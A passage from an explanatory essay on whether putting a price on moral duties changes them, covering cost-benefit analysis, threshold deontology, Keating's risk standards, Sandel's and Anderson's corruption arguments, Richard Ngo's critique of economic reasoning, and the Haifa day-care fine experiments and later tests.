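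Kelman also answered the argument that officials price lives whether they admit it or not, which he thought confused two ways of deciding. In a cost-benefit analysis, the analyst first sets the value of a life, and the decision follows from the arithmetic. An official who deliberates without such an analysis may learn what value her decision implies only when someone calculates it afterwards, so the value played no part in her reasoning.

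He is right about how such officials think, but Butters, Calfee and Ippolito were worried about people who die because one programme spends far more per life saved than another. That problem is real, but an official can solve it without putting a price on life, by moving money to the programmes that save more lives for the same spending. Solow made a similar point about hospital beds and preventive medicine. She needs a dollar value only when she has to compare lives with something else, such as lower taxes.

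Kelman's weakest conclusion is his third, that governments should not spend heavily on data for cost-benefit analysis or promote it further. DeLong found it hard to believe that the world suffered from too much rationality, and the economist Bruce Yandle doubted that many regulators had Abraham Lincoln's wisdom to rely on instead of cost-benefit analysis. Kelman himself agreed that officials should study the consequences of their decisions systematically. A regulator who puts the rights of asthmatics first still needs to know how many there are and how different levels of pollution affect them.

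### Putting a violation on the scale

If the trouble with cost-benefit analysis is that it leaves out duties, analysts could include them. Hansson, as quoted by Oxford University Press, suggests they might do this "by assigning negative weights to violations of prima facie rights and duties". A prima facie duty holds unless a more important duty conflicts with it. The analyst would decide how bad each violation is and enter that as a cost.

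Kelman's example of the police chief shows how this would work. Suppose framing the innocent man would prevent 400 thefts of $10,000 each, or $4 million in all, and his suffering counts as a $2 million cost. Without any weights, the plan has a net benefit of $2 million. If the analyst adds a $20 million penalty for convicting an innocent man, the plan has a net cost of $18 million.

Thieves also violate people's rights, so although that answer looks right, it leaves out the violations the plan would prevent. If the analyst is consistent and adds a modest $50,000 for each theft prevented, the plan's benefits rise by $20 million to $24 million. Its costs are $22 million, so by this reasoning the chief should frame the man after all.

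The analyst is now trying to keep the total of violations low, whoever commits them. A constraint instead forbids the chief to do this to this man, even if doing it would prevent wrongs by others. The analyst could count only the government's violations and make the penalty much larger, but enough small gains would exceed it, and on Raz's account some of those gains should never have counted. Weights may still be better than nothing in an office that would otherwise ignore rights. Hansson notes, however, that analysts mention such all-inclusive studies in defence of the method much more often than they carry them out, and he thinks it is safer to treat any cost-benefit analysis as one input into a decision than to let it settle the decision.

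### When keeping a duty costs many lives

Suppose a police chief knows that a mob will kill everyone in a town of 1,000 people unless he convicts an innocent man. Some philosophers would still forbid the conviction. Kant argued that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. But most people who believe in constraints don't go that far, and many adopt the threshold view, that a constraint holds until the harm from keeping it becomes very great.

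The simplest version sets the threshold as a number of lives. If the threshold is 1,000, the chief may not frame the man to save 999 people, but he may do it to save 1,000. Many versions count only deaths and other grave harms towards the threshold, so no number of headaches could reach it. This is one way the threshold view differs from giving the constraint a heavy weight.

In *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), the legal philosopher Larry Alexander argued that any such number is arbitrary. It is hard to say why it should be 1,000 and not 900 or 1,100. It is also strange that the chief would be doing a terrible wrong when 999 people are in danger, but may go ahead as soon as one more person moves into the town.

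One reply is that lawmakers also draw arbitrary lines, such as speed limits and voting ages. This is justified because they must choose some number, and people can then follow it. But nobody legislates the moral threshold, so this reply is more useful to a government writing rules than to the chief.

Another reply is that economists also have a switching point. At $14.2 million a life, the Department of Transportation will favour a barrier that saves one life for $14.1 million and reject one that costs $14.3 million. But the choice matters little near that line, because the barrier's costs and benefits are nearly equal. The threshold view, by contrast, has a jump, which Kaplow and Shavell ruled out by assuming continuity and Chang was willing to accept. Its defenders could remove the jump by letting the constraint weaken gradually as the number of lives rises, but then the constraint starts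 to look like a heavy weight again.

The most plausible reply is that the boundary is vague. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet some men are clearly bald. Similarly, it can be clear that the chief may not frame a man to save two people but may do so to save a million, even if no exact number marks where this changes. This doesn't help him decide borderline cases. But if he rejects thresholds altogether, he must either let the million die or frame innocent men whenever doing so has a small net benefit. Most people are more confident that both of these are wrong than that a moral theory has to be precise.

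### The problem of small risks

Almost everything people do gives somebody else a small chance of dying. Keating (2019), in *Between absolutism and efficiency*, accepts that if nobody were allowed to put another person's life at risk, the law would have to forbid driving, cycling and perhaps even walking. Giving death infinite weight leads to the same result, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of an infinitely bad outcome is infinitely bad.

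The obvious repair is to forbid only risks above a certain size, such as one in a million, but the limit has to apply to a whole activity and to everyone it endangers, and it can't be the only test. Otherwise a factory could expose ten million people to a risk of one in two million each and do nothing wrong, although it should expect to kill five of them. A driver could also make a thousand trips that were each just below the limit.

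Requiring consent doesn't work either. Keating points out that if everyone had a right to be free of risk, anyone could refuse to sell that right at any price and bring social life to a halt. The philosopher Robert Nozick would permit some crossings of a person's moral boundaries if that person receives full compensation, but a person who has been killed can't be compensated.

Keating's own answer starts from what people need in order to run their own lives. They need their health and their limbs, but they also need to be free to act, and they can't farm, build or travel without endangering somebody. Eliminating all risk would therefore protect one of these essential conditions by taking away the other. So everyone has to accept a background level of risk, even though it is certain to kill some people. They owe each other protection from significant risk, meaning risk above that level.

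### Between absolute safety and the greatest net benefit

Keating thinks lawyers and economists wrongly assume that they must either forbid every trade-off with safety or seek the greatest net benefit. He finds an alternative in American law, which has three standards of precaution:

- The safe-level standard requires the removal of all significant risk. Under the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, for example, there must be a "reasonable certainty" that pesticide residue on food will do no harm.
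- The feasibility standard, which is common in workplace law, requires firms to reduce significant risk as far as they can without endangering the activity itself. The legal scholar Dov Waisman describes the limit as the point at which regulation would threaten an industry's existence or competitive stability.
- The cost-benefit standard requires precautions only up to the point where another dollar spent on safety would prevent less than a dollar's worth of harm.

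Suppose a cotton industry employs 100,000 people and earns $600 million a year before paying for dust controls. Without controls, the dust kills forty workers a year. The table below uses invented costs and the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per life.

| Dust controls | Cost a year | Deaths a year | Cost of each extra life saved | Net benefit a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 40 | – | $0 |
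| Basic | $60 million | 20 | $3 million | $224 million |
| Better | $160 million | 10 | $10 million | $266 million |
| Advanced | $310 million | 4 | $25 million | $201 million |
| Sealed machines | $1,000 million | 1 | $230 million | −$446 million |

An economist would choose the better controls because they have the largest net benefit, and ten workers would die each year. If regulators regard one death a year among 100,000 workers as insignificant, the safe-level standard requires sealed machines, which the industry can't afford, so it would close. The feasibility standard requires the advanced controls. The industry would still earn $290 million, and four workers would die each year. The advanced controls save six more lives than the better controls for another $150 million, and their net benefit is $65 million lower.

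Keating defends the extra spending on the ground that some harms differ from other losses in kind as well as size. Death, blindness and chronic pain take away abilities that people need whatever they want to do with their lives, whereas most benefits are useful only to people with particular aims. He thinks most people already treat the two differently. Someone may break a drowning man's arm to pull him out of the water, but may not break it, without his consent, to give him an injection that would make him a genius.

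It follows that the more serious and lasting a harm is, the more precaution people owe against it, and only something of comparable importance can justify the risk. Keating borrows an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. During the broadcast of a football match, a piece of equipment has fallen on a technician, who is in agony and may die. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast for half an hour. If twenty million viewers would each pay $1 to keep watching, the total is $20 million, more than the $14.2 million value placed on his life. A careful economist would object that the $14.2 million figure applies only to small risks, but a large enough audience would pay more than any figure she used instead. Keating thinks that no amount of disappointment, spread over any number of viewers, is comparable to the technician's suffering.

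Keating accepts cost-benefit analysis for losses that money can repair. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie* (1910), a ship stayed tied to a dock during a violent storm and damaged it. The court allowed this because the ship would otherwise almost certainly have been lost, but it made the shipowner pay for the dock. Damaging the dock was the right choice because it cost less than losing the ship, and the payment made it fair. The cotton industry cannot compensate its dead workers, so Keating thinks fairness requires it to take more care beforehand.

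The usual objection to feasibility is that the money could save more lives elsewhere. If a road scheme could save a life for $10 million, the industry's extra $150 million would save fifteen people there instead of six in the mills. Keating replies that employers have a particular responsibility to their own workers. It would be bizarre, he says, for a manufacturer to answer an injured customer's claim by giving to the American Cancer Society because that would save more lives. He also doubts that anyone is ever in a position to make the trade, and nothing in the example sends the mills' savings to the road scheme. This is a good answer for an employer, but it is less convincing for a government that pays for both programmes out of the same budget, because the government has responsibilities to the drivers too.

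Keating's argument from the workers' claims also does not explain why protection under a feasibility standard should depend on an industry's wealth. If the cotton industry earned only $200 million, it could not afford the advanced controls, and the standard would permit ten deaths a year instead of four. The workers would be just as vulnerable and have the same claim to protection, but they would get less of it because their employers were poorer. Keating's defence is that the survival of some industries matters more than reducing their risks to a safe level, and he mentions cotton milling and oil refining, which lawmakers thought the economy could not do without. He accepts that the standard is only as good as that judgement. A regulator would find it much harder to make the same case for an industry whose products were not essential.

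## The case that pricing changes the obligation itself

An economist who puts a price on a duty assumes that the price doesn't change the duty. Kelman doubted this, warning that pricing a thing makes people value it less. Other writers have tried to explain how that could happen. They think that once a day-care centre charges for late collection, a father who used to be obliged to arrive on time is obliged to pay instead, and that the teacher may be worse off even if the fee is the right amount.

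### Unfairness and corruption

Michael Sandel, an American political philosopher, is the best-known defender of this view. In *Market Reasoning as Moral Reasoning* (2013), he wrote that putting a price on every human activity "erodes certain moral and civic goods". He had made the argument earlier in a pair of Oxford lectures, *What Money Can't Buy* (1998), which separated two objections to buying and selling things such as kidneys, babies and military service.

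One objection is unfairness, which the lectures called coercion. A peasant who sells a kidney to feed his starving family agrees to the sale but has no real alternative. If nobody were that desperate, this objection would be no reason to forbid kidney sales. The other objection is corruption, meaning that buying and selling degrades certain things. If selling a part of the human body degrades it, a millionaire who sells a kidney does wrong too.

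Military service shows how both objections apply to a duty. In the American Civil War, a man drafted by the Union could hire a substitute or pay the government $300, about a year's wages for a labourer. To an economist, this improves on a plain draft because if a merchant would pay $300 to stay at home and a labourer would serve for that amount, both gain. The economist would consider a paid volunteer army better still, because all taxpayers share the cost of hiring soldiers.

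The unfairness objection is that the labourer may go only because he is poor. Sandel noted that African Americans made up 30 per cent of US army troops in the Gulf War, almost three times their share of the population, and that children of the richest 15 per cent enlisted at a fifth of the national rate. A country could answer this objection by making incomes more equal while keeping its volunteer army, but that would not answer the corruption objection. Sandel argued that citizens who govern themselves need a sense of obligation to one another, and that treating military service as a commodity damages it. If he is right, the merchant who pays $300 for a soldier has still not done his own duty.

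This won't persuade anyone who sees soldiering as a dangerous job like mining, and Sandel accepted that he had to make the corruption argument separately for each good. But the argument fits some duties well. Hardly anyone would let a juror send a paid replacement, even if the replacement were wiser and both were happy with the fee.

In *The Egalitarian Intuition*, a reply to Sandel in Boston Review, the philosopher Debra Satz argues that inequality often explains our reactions to a market better than corruption does. She would ask whether the market greatly increases the supply of something people need, and whether it lets people deal with each other as equals. A market in draft places does badly on both counts. The army needs the same number of men whoever pays, so payment only changes who goes, and those who go tend to be poor. Inequality explains much of what is wrong with the $300 fee,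 but it doesn't explain the case of the juror, who may be no richer than his replacement.

### Fees and fines

In *What Money Can't Buy*, Sandel (2012) distinguishes fines, which are sanctions, from fees, which are prices. His example is a rich hiker who throws a beer can into the Grand Canyon. A fine leaves the littering shameful, but a permit to litter, sold for the same amount, would remove the shame.

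Sandel claims that replacing a fine with a fee changes what people think they owe, and he uses this to explain the behaviour of the late parents at the day-care centres. In a passage that The Wilson Quarterly (2014) quotes, he said that the parents used to feel guilty, but once there was a charge they saw late collection "as a service for which they were willing to pay".

In 1997 Sandel made the same argument about climate change in the New York Times. The United States wanted any international limits on emissions to let rich countries pay for cuts abroad instead of making them at home, and he compared this to letting people pay to litter. The Times received many scathing letters, mostly from economists, though Sandel's old economics professor wrote to him sympathetically.

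The economists had a good argument for letting factories pay each other to cut emissions. Suppose one factory can cut its emissions for $200 a ton and another for $1,000 a ton. If the law makes each of them cut a ton, the total cost is $1,200. If the second factory can pay the first to cut both tons, the total cost is $400 and emissions fall by the same amount.

Sandel later accepted part of this. He agreed that litter spoils the place where it lies, while a ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, and that emitting some is not wrong in itself, since people do it whenever they breathe out. He still objected to "the outsourcing of an obligation". He feared that rich countries would keep their wasteful habits if they could pay others to cut emissions, and that this would undermine the sense of shared sacrifice that international cooperation may need.

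*Does Paying to Pollute Make Pollution Seem Less Bad?* (Kim 2024) reports an experiment in which more than 2,000 Americans read about an invented pollutant called malzene. People who learned that the government used market-based rules to control malzene did not find the pollution less morally objectionable. A short description of an imaginary chemical cannot reproduce years of living with tradable permits, but the result counts against the idea that a price by itself removes the stigma of polluting.

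A price may still be the better choice even where it weakens people's sense of duty. *Giving Economists Their Due*, another reply to Sandel in Boston Review, argues that when too few people volunteer, money may bring in enough of them even if it drives out every moral motive. Sandel similarly concedes that he might try paying children to read if it improved their reading dramatically, but he would want everyone to remember that it was a bribe.

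### Respect, love and use

To explain how a price could degrade something, Sandel relied partly on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who set out her full theory in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). Economists treat value as an amount, so a person might value a car more than a bicycle and a friend more than either. Anderson thinks people also value things in different ways. They use a car, respect a colleague and love a child, and valuing something more for its use never amounts to respecting it.

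Anderson thinks markets are suited to things that people properly value by using them. The buyer and seller need not care about each other, anyone who can pay may have the goods, and nobody asks why the buyer wants them. A dissatisfied customer usually goes elsewhere instead of trying to change how the shop is run. These rules work well for selling bicycles, but she thinks they are bad rules for parenthood. One of her main examples is commercial surrogacy, in which a woman bears a child for a couple in return for a fee.

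Sandel's lectures describe the case of Mary Beth Whitehead, who agreed to bear a child for William and Elizabeth Stern and then refused to give up the baby. The contract required her to renounce her rights as a mother. If the baby was born with an abnormality, the Sterns had to support it financially but did not have to take it. The New Jersey Supreme Court threw out the contract and compared it to the sale of a child.

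However high the fee, the contract would have replaced a parent's obligations with those of a buyer and a seller. Parents have to look after whatever child they have, whereas a buyer can reject faulty goods. Most people hope that a pregnant woman will grow attached to her child, but a surrogate has to avoid this if she is to hand the baby over. Anderson objected that she must "repress whatever parental love she feels for the child".

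Anderson's theory is harder to apply when people value something in two ways at once. The day-care teacher works for a salary and may also love the children, and a good nurse respects the patients who pay for her time. So payment alone doesn't show that anyone has stopped valuing something properly. Anderson can reply that paying nurses does no harm as long as professional standards, and not the market, decide how they treat their patients. By the same reasoning, a late fee need not do any harm if the father pays it and still apologises.

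Sandel also pointed out that Anderson has to say where the proper way of valuing pregnancy comes from. If it comes from current custom, her objection will weaken as surrogacy becomes more common. If it comes from the nature of pregnancy, she has to claim that nature gives social practices a fixed purpose, which many people doubt. Sandel dealt with this by comparing cases and revising his judgements as he went. He asked whether surrogacy was more like selling a baby or selling sperm, and the comparison left him with doubts about selling sperm.

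### Four kinds of relationship

The anthropologist Alan Fiske was more interested in how people actually deal with each other than in how they ought to value things. In *The Four Elementary Forms of Sociality* (1992), he argued that people everywhere use four basic kinds of relationship, and each suggests a different answer to what the father owes for the teacher's lost half hour:

| Relationship | How people decide what they owe | What the father might do |
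|---|---|---|
| Communal sharing | People give what they can and take what they need, without keeping count | Thank her, and help when she needs something |
| Authority ranking | Those of higher rank give orders and protection, and those below obey | Accept a reprimand from whoever is in charge |
| Equality matching | People take turns and return like for like | Give her half an hour of his own time |
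| Market pricing | People pay in proportion, at a set rate | Pay $30 |

Fiske matched each relationship to a kind of measurement. In communal sharing, people notice only who belongs to the group. In authority ranking, a captain is above a lieutenant, but not by any particular amount. In equality matching, people can say how far apart they are, so the father can be one favour behind. Only market pricing uses ratios, such as a dollar a minute, which let people compare the value of an evening with that of a bicycle. An economist who prices a duty in one of the other relationships has to supply a rate that people in that relationship don't use.

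People often take offence when someone mistakes one relationship for another. A guest who offers his hosts $40 for dinner will probably insult them, even if that is a fair price for the meal.

Fiske's theory helps explain how a fee could change an obligation, but the change isn't always for the worse. The German sociologist Georg Simmel pointed out in *The Philosophy of Money* (1900) that a peasant who owed his lord labour became freer when he could pay money instead, because the lord could no longer tell him how to spend his days. Few people would want to restore the personal obligation that the payment replaced.

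### Changing what a price means

Fiske thought that the four relationships exist everywhere, but that cultures differ over which one governs land, work or marriage. The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski think this kind of variety undermines much of the case against pricing. In *Markets Without Symbolic Limits* (2015), they argue that when a payment seems disrespectful, the cause is a convention, which people can change.

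In his lectures, Sandel retells the historian Christopher Hill's story of a rich student who left him a five-pound tip at the end of term, and assumes that Hill thought it an indignity. But Adam Smith saw nothing wrong with paying university teachers according to how many students they attracted. The sociologist Viviana Zelizer found that many Americans in the early nineteenth century thought life insurance profane because it put a money value on a death, but by the end of the century many expected a responsible father to have a policy.

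Brennan and Jaworski also argue that people should change conventions that do serious harm. Their example is the Fore people of Papua New Guinea, who showed respect for the dead by eating them and caught a fatal brain disease as a result. Similarly, they argue, if a market in kidneys would save many lives and the only objection is that payment seems disrespectful, people should stop seeing payment that way.

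This is a strong reply to anyone who objects only that payment sends the wrong message. It does less to help the guest who offers $40 for dinner, because he cannot change the convention on his own that evening. Brennan and Jaworski accept that people should usually respect such conventions when doing so is not much of a burden. The reply also has little bearing on Whitehead's case, because most of what was wrong with the contract lay in its terms, which required her to hand over her baby whatever the money meant.

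In *Markets Without Limits* (2016), Brennan and Jaworski sum up their view as the principle that if people may do something for free, they may do it for money. Under this principle, the teacher may sell the half hour, but the father gains no right to take it without her agreement. So if the manager sets the fee without asking her, she has a complaint that doesn't depend on claims about corruption or the meaning of money.

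### Ngo against the "econ-brained"

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, makes a different case, about power and trust. In his March 2026 essay *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, he calls people "econ-brained" if they apply economic ideas too broadly. He uses "autonomy" to mean roughly the ability of a person, family or nation to survive and pursue its plans even when others work against it. He thinks the benefits of efficiency are easy to count, while the benefits of autonomy take longer to appear and tend to be overlooked.

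One of Ngo's reasons is that economists struggle to describe groups and their interests. Social trust and national identity are hard to express in economic terms, although he thinks they are good predictors of a country's prosperity. Readers replied that economists already study how trust and culture affect growth. They do, but that research doesn't give an official a figure to enter in a cost-benefit analysis. If each small breach of duty weakens public trust by an amount too small to measure, an analyst who considers one breach at a time will leave out the damage.

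Ngo also argues that economists neglect threats and commitments, because they usually assume that people act in their own interests at each moment. One of his examples is the punishment of criminals. Suppose a town spends $50,000 to catch and imprison a thief who stole $1,000. Taken alone, this wastes money. But if the town never prosecuted, it might suffer 200 thefts a year and lose $200,000. If it always prosecutes and only two people a year still steal, it loses $2,000 to theft and spends $100,000 on punishment, saving $98,000 overall.

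Economists can make this calculation too, by comparing policies instead of single cases. Thomas Schelling shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics largely for his work on threats and commitments. The computer scientist Wei Dai gave Ngo a similar answer from his own experience. Ngo's essay had praised Dai for refusing, on moral grounds, to invest in the AI company Anthropic, and so giving up a return of more than 400 times his money. Dai later said about 100 times was closer.

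Dai replied that he had been fairly "econ-brained" when he made the decision. He had wanted to avoid signalling approval of Anthropic's plans, to protect his reputation for thinking carefully about the future, and to avoid the bias that owning the shares might cause. He also thought he was allowed to count his moral values among his preferences. He said all these ideas are now part of mainstream economics.

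Ngo answered that investing is not a credible signal of approval in the economist's sense, because someone who disliked Anthropic's plans could buy the shares as easily as someone who liked them. Refusing to invest signals disapproval only in a community that expects people not to fund what they disapprove of, or punishes them for doing so. Dai agreed that the formal theories are far from adequate and that he mostly relies on intuition. He thought the theories fall short because the problem is hard, not because economists had neglected it.

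Dai seems right that signalling and commitment belong to economics. The part of Ngo's argument that remains is about how people should make decisions. The town's policy, like the father's promise to the teacher, works only if nobody reconsiders it case by case.

Ngo's strongest argument is against the assumption that everything can be traded. Nobody can safely trust a leader who would sell his integrity at the right price, even when nobody makes an offer. Ngo originally added that countries that sell territory to their neighbours find it harder to defend the rest. When a reader mentioned that France sold Louisiana and Russia sold Alaska, he changed "sell" to "concede" and explained that he meant land next to a neighbour who might want more.

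Another reader improved the argument by pointing out that markets depend on things like the rule of law. If people could buy court verdicts, they couldn't rely on any contract, and prices would mean little.

Ngo's main example for duties is prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Economists like them because anyone who knows something can profit by betting on it, so the odds come to reflect what people know. But Ngo expects some officials to bet on secrets they know, and eventually to make decisions so that their bets pay off.

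He also describes how a prediction market could hide a bribe. Suppose a company wants a minister to abolish a tariff. It sets up a market on which day in June she will announce this, and promises to refund every bet if she doesn't. It sells up to 10,000 tickets for each day at $1 each, and a winning ticket pays $30. The minister anonymously buys all the tickets for 17 June and makes the announcement that day. She collects $300,000 on tickets that cost her $10,000, so the company has paid her $290,000 without the two having to speak.

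One reader thought it seldom matters if somebody profits from knowing a date early. The reader worried more about sabotage, because anyone working on a large project could bet that it would fail and then cause the failure. Governments could forbid officials to bet, much as they forbid insiders to trade on company secrets. Ngo expects such a rule to be harder to enforce when payments are anonymous and anyone can open a market on any question.

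Brennan and Jaworski's reply doesn't weaken this argument, because the harm doesn't depend on what money means to anyone. People rely on the minister to decide on the merits, and they can no longer do so once her decision is for sale. The argument covers judges, officials and others whose duties many people depend on. It applies much less to a father who is late on a Friday, although the teacher also needs to rely on him.

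In a 2026 forum thread about whether people can offset the harm of working at AI companies, Ngo went further and called economic-style reasoning "a way of subverting moral obligations". He promised to say more in the second part of his retrospective on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. That part, *What just happened?*, had appeared by the end of August 2026. It is mostly a history of how researchers worried about AI came to justify speeding it up, for example by arguing that fast progress now would leave less room for a dangerous jump later.

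Ngo thinks arguments of this sort are so flexible that people can use them to justify whatever they already want to do. He compares them to the reasoning of an investor who says the market is in a bubble but he will sell before it drops. Ngo doesn't trust himself to judge such cases either. This is a good reason to be suspicious of convenient calculations, but it is a claim about how people deceive themselves and doesn't show that putting a price on a duty changes it.

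## Do fines and payments weaken the sense of duty?

Sandel thinks the fine at the day-care centres stopped parents from feeling guilty about being late. If he is right, putting a price on a duty should make people feel less obliged, and so break it more often than we would expect from the cost alone. Economists call this crowding out. An experimenter can easily count how often people break a duty, but finding out why is much harder.

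### Ten day-care centres in Haifa

Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, between January and June 1998. Each had about 34 children and closed at four in the afternoon. The parents' contract gave the closing time but no consequence for coming late. Teachers took turns waiting with children whose parents were late. Parents rarely arrived after half past four.

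The researchers counted late pickups for four weeks. Then six of the centres, picked at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for every child collected after ten past four. The centres added the fines to the monthly bill, and the money went to the owner, not to the teacher who had stayed late. After twelve weeks the six centres cancelled the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks. The other four centres never had a fine.

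| Late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, during the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

In the centres that fined parents for lateness, late collections rose from about one in twenty collections to about one in ten, and they did not fall when the fine ended.

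This is very unlikely to be luck. Lateness rose more in each of the six centres with a fine than in any of the four without one. If the fine had made no difference, a random choice of six centres would have picked the six with the biggest increases only once in 210 tries.

The fine was small, but a parent who came half an hour late paid as much as a well-paid babysitter would have charged, since babysitters earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would have stopped the lateness. They mention that many American centres charge more, in proportion to the delay, and seem to have few late parents.

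### A favour for sale or a threat withdrawn

One of Gneezy and Rustichini's explanations is close to Sandel's. Before the fine, parents may have thought the teacher was doing them a favour after her working day, and that they shouldn't take advantage of her patience. Once lateness had a price, they could buy as much of it as they liked. This explains why lateness rose but not why it stayed high after the fine was removed, since the teacher's extra time was then a favour again and parents should have gone back to being careful. Gneezy and Rustichini had to add another social rule, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", and admitted that needing three rules to explain three facts was not ideal.

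They found some support in another experiment, in which they paid people 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Some people also earned 3 shekels for each correct answer, some 1 shekel, some a tenth of a shekel, and some nothing extra. Those offered a tenth of a shekel did worse than every other group, including those offered nothing extra. The tiny payment seems to have turned something people had agreed to do properly into a badly paid job.

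The other explanation is that the fine taught parents that the manager was lenient, and it involves no sense of duty. Because the contract did not mention lateness, parents didn't know whether she would expel their child if they were late too often. Suppose a father would pay 30 shekels to avoid leaving work early. He thinks each late arrival has a 1 in 100 chance of getting his child expelled, which would be as bad as losing 5,000 shekels. That risk is equivalent to losing 50 shekels each time he is late, so he leaves work early. Then the manager announces a fine of 10 shekels. He concludes that a stricter manager would have done something worse, so 10 shekels is the most he has to fear, and he stays at work. When she cancels the fine, he still thinks she is lenient, and he can now be late without paying anything.

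This explains both the rise in lateness and its persistence with a single assumption. It also fits the timing, because lateness climbed over three or four weeks, as it would if parents were testing how the centre reacted. But a change in attitudes might also take a few weeks to spread, and Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that they could not rule out either explanation from their data.

They also describe a third possibility. Once one parent is late, a teacher has to stay anyway, so the next late parent barely inconveniences her. Before the fine, nearly everyone at a centre might have been on time. The fine might then have led enough parents to come late that none felt responsible for keeping the teacher there. Cancelling the fine would not necessarily reverse this.

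The fine weakened a sense of duty only if parents had been coming on time because they thought they owed it to the teacher. If they had been coming on time because they were afraid of losing their place, they only learned from the fine that they had less to fear.

### Checking the day-care result

The economist Ariel Rubinstein found the result hard to believe. *Revenge of the Game Theorist*, a blog post about his criticism of behavioural economics, quotes his complaints that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he could not get permission to speak to the teachers. If the counts are wrong, the odds of 1 in 210 don't support the result.

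Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment with some changes that Rubinstein had suggested, including that the managers agree to let him phone them and ask about it. Ten centres took part for eighteen weeks, and six charged the same 10-shekel fine for part of that time. Lateness rose in the centres with the fine and did not change in the others. After the fine ended, lateness rose again, by more than chance would easily explain.

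This time they recorded how often each family was late. The families that were late most often before the fine also increased their lateness the most. If the fine worked mainly by removing guilt, one might expect the biggest change among the most conscientious parents, who would have felt the most guilt about being late. The pattern looks more like people who already wanted to be late finding out that they could get away with it. But it doesn't settle the matter, because parents with awkward working hours would also have the most reason to buy extra time.

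The second study seems to exist only as a draft. A reader commenting on *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, could find it only on Rubinstein's website. The draft is short, has graphs but no table of results, and gives both the fourth and the fifth week as the start of the fine. It supports the original result, but less than a finished paper would.

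In 2020 a group of legal scholars and economists tried to reproduce the effect in an online survey. They asked some people what they would do in the day-care case and others about reporting their income for tax. In both cases people said they would break the rule less often if there was a fine, and when the fine ended they went back to their original answers. The fine did little to weaken their social motives, and it did not change their worries about unknown consequences in the way the information explanation predicts.

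Survey respondents have never met the teacher and can't spend three weeks finding out how strict the manager is, so the survey is a weak test of what happened in Haifa. Its results still count against the idea that people automatically treat any fine as a price, because that should show up even in an imaginary day-care centre.

### Fees, fines and who gets the money

*Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019) reports the most useful laboratory test, designed to separate the price explanation from six others. Each participant accepted a contract to do a task that took real effort, and received the money immediately. Anyone who then failed to do the work kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Some participants could break the contract without paying anything, some had to pay the partner a small sum, and others had to pay in proportion to the extra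 work.

On average, people in all three groups did the same amount of work, but this average combined two opposite effects. When participants had to pay for not doing the work, those who cared mainly about their own earnings did more of it, as an economist would expect, while those who cared about other people did less.

In a fourth group, the payment went to the experimenter instead of the partner. The participants who cared about other people did more of the work than they did with no payment. Kornhauser and his colleagues conclude that people treat a fine as a price when it looks like an exchange between the partners, and as a penalty when it doesn't.

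This is good evidence that a payment can weaken a moral motive, but it does not fit the day-care experiment well. In Haifa the owner got the money, and the teacher who had to stay got nothing. If parents had distinguished between the owner and the teacher, they should have seen the fine as a penalty, and conscientious parents should have become more punctual. Perhaps they thought of the centre as a single party, or never considered where the money went.

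Sandel would expect people to behave better under a fine than under a fee, because a fine keeps the act shameful. Teixeira (2024), in *Fines vs. Fees*, found the opposite. Participants in an online game could take money from another player. Some had to pay a fixed fee before taking anything, and others had to pay a fine of the same amount afterwards. Both penalties made people take money less often, but the fee worked better. The fee also reduced the total amount taken, while the fine had no significant effect on it.

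People who took money despite the penalty took more than they would have without one. They also thought taking a large amount was more acceptable when there was a penalty. Teixeira describes their reasoning as "if you do, you should make the most of it." In Haifa, too, the fine was the same for a delay of fifteen minutes or fifty, so it gave parents who were already going to be late no reason to hurry. Gneezy and Rustichini counted late arrivals but not minutes, so their figures would not show whether late parents came even later.

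Teixeira also shows that an experimenter can easily mistake the arithmetic effect of a penalty for a weaker sense of duty. Suppose a player who wants an equal split has 200 points and the other player has 800. Without a penalty she takes 300, leaving each with 500. If she loses 100 points for taking, she takes 350, leaving each with 450. She takes more, but she still wants an equal split. To allow for this, Teixeira compares her with a player who started with 100 points and faced no penalty.

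### Guilt that people can pay off

There is another way to interpret Kornhauser's fourth group. Paying the partner makes up for some of the harm, and paying the experimenter does not. In Ellingsen and Mohlin (2022), in *A Model of Social Duties*, guilt works in just this way. A parent who comes late feels guilty in proportion to the harm he has caused, minus whatever he has paid towards it:

cost of being late = fine + dutifulness × (teacher's loss − fine)

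The table uses invented figures for two fathers. A higher dutifulness number means that a person takes their obligations more seriously. The teacher loses evening time worth 20 shekels, and the fine is 10 shekels.

| | Cost of coming on time | Cost of being late without a fine | Cost of being late with a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very dutiful father (1.7) with an important meeting | 30 | 34 | 10 + 17 = 27 |
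| Less dutiful father (0.6) with a minor task | 15 | 12 | 10 + 6 = 16 |

Without a fine, the very dutiful father leaves his meeting to arrive on time, while the less dutiful father comes late. A fine reverses this by halving the very dutiful father's guilt, so that he comes late, and by deterring the less dutiful father, who mostly notices the money.

Ellingsen and Mohlin show that a fine smaller than the teacher's loss can make a parent less punctual only if being on time costs the parent more than the lateness costs the teacher. An economist would want these parents to be late, as long as they paid for it. So a fine could increase lateness without weakening anyone's sense of duty. A very dutiful father can take his obligations as seriously as ever and still be late because he thinks the fine makes up for part of the harm.

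However, this model doesn't explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended. In the model, the very dutiful father's guilt then goes back to 34 shekels, so he should be on time again. The model also assumes he believes the fine compensated the teacher, although she received none of it.

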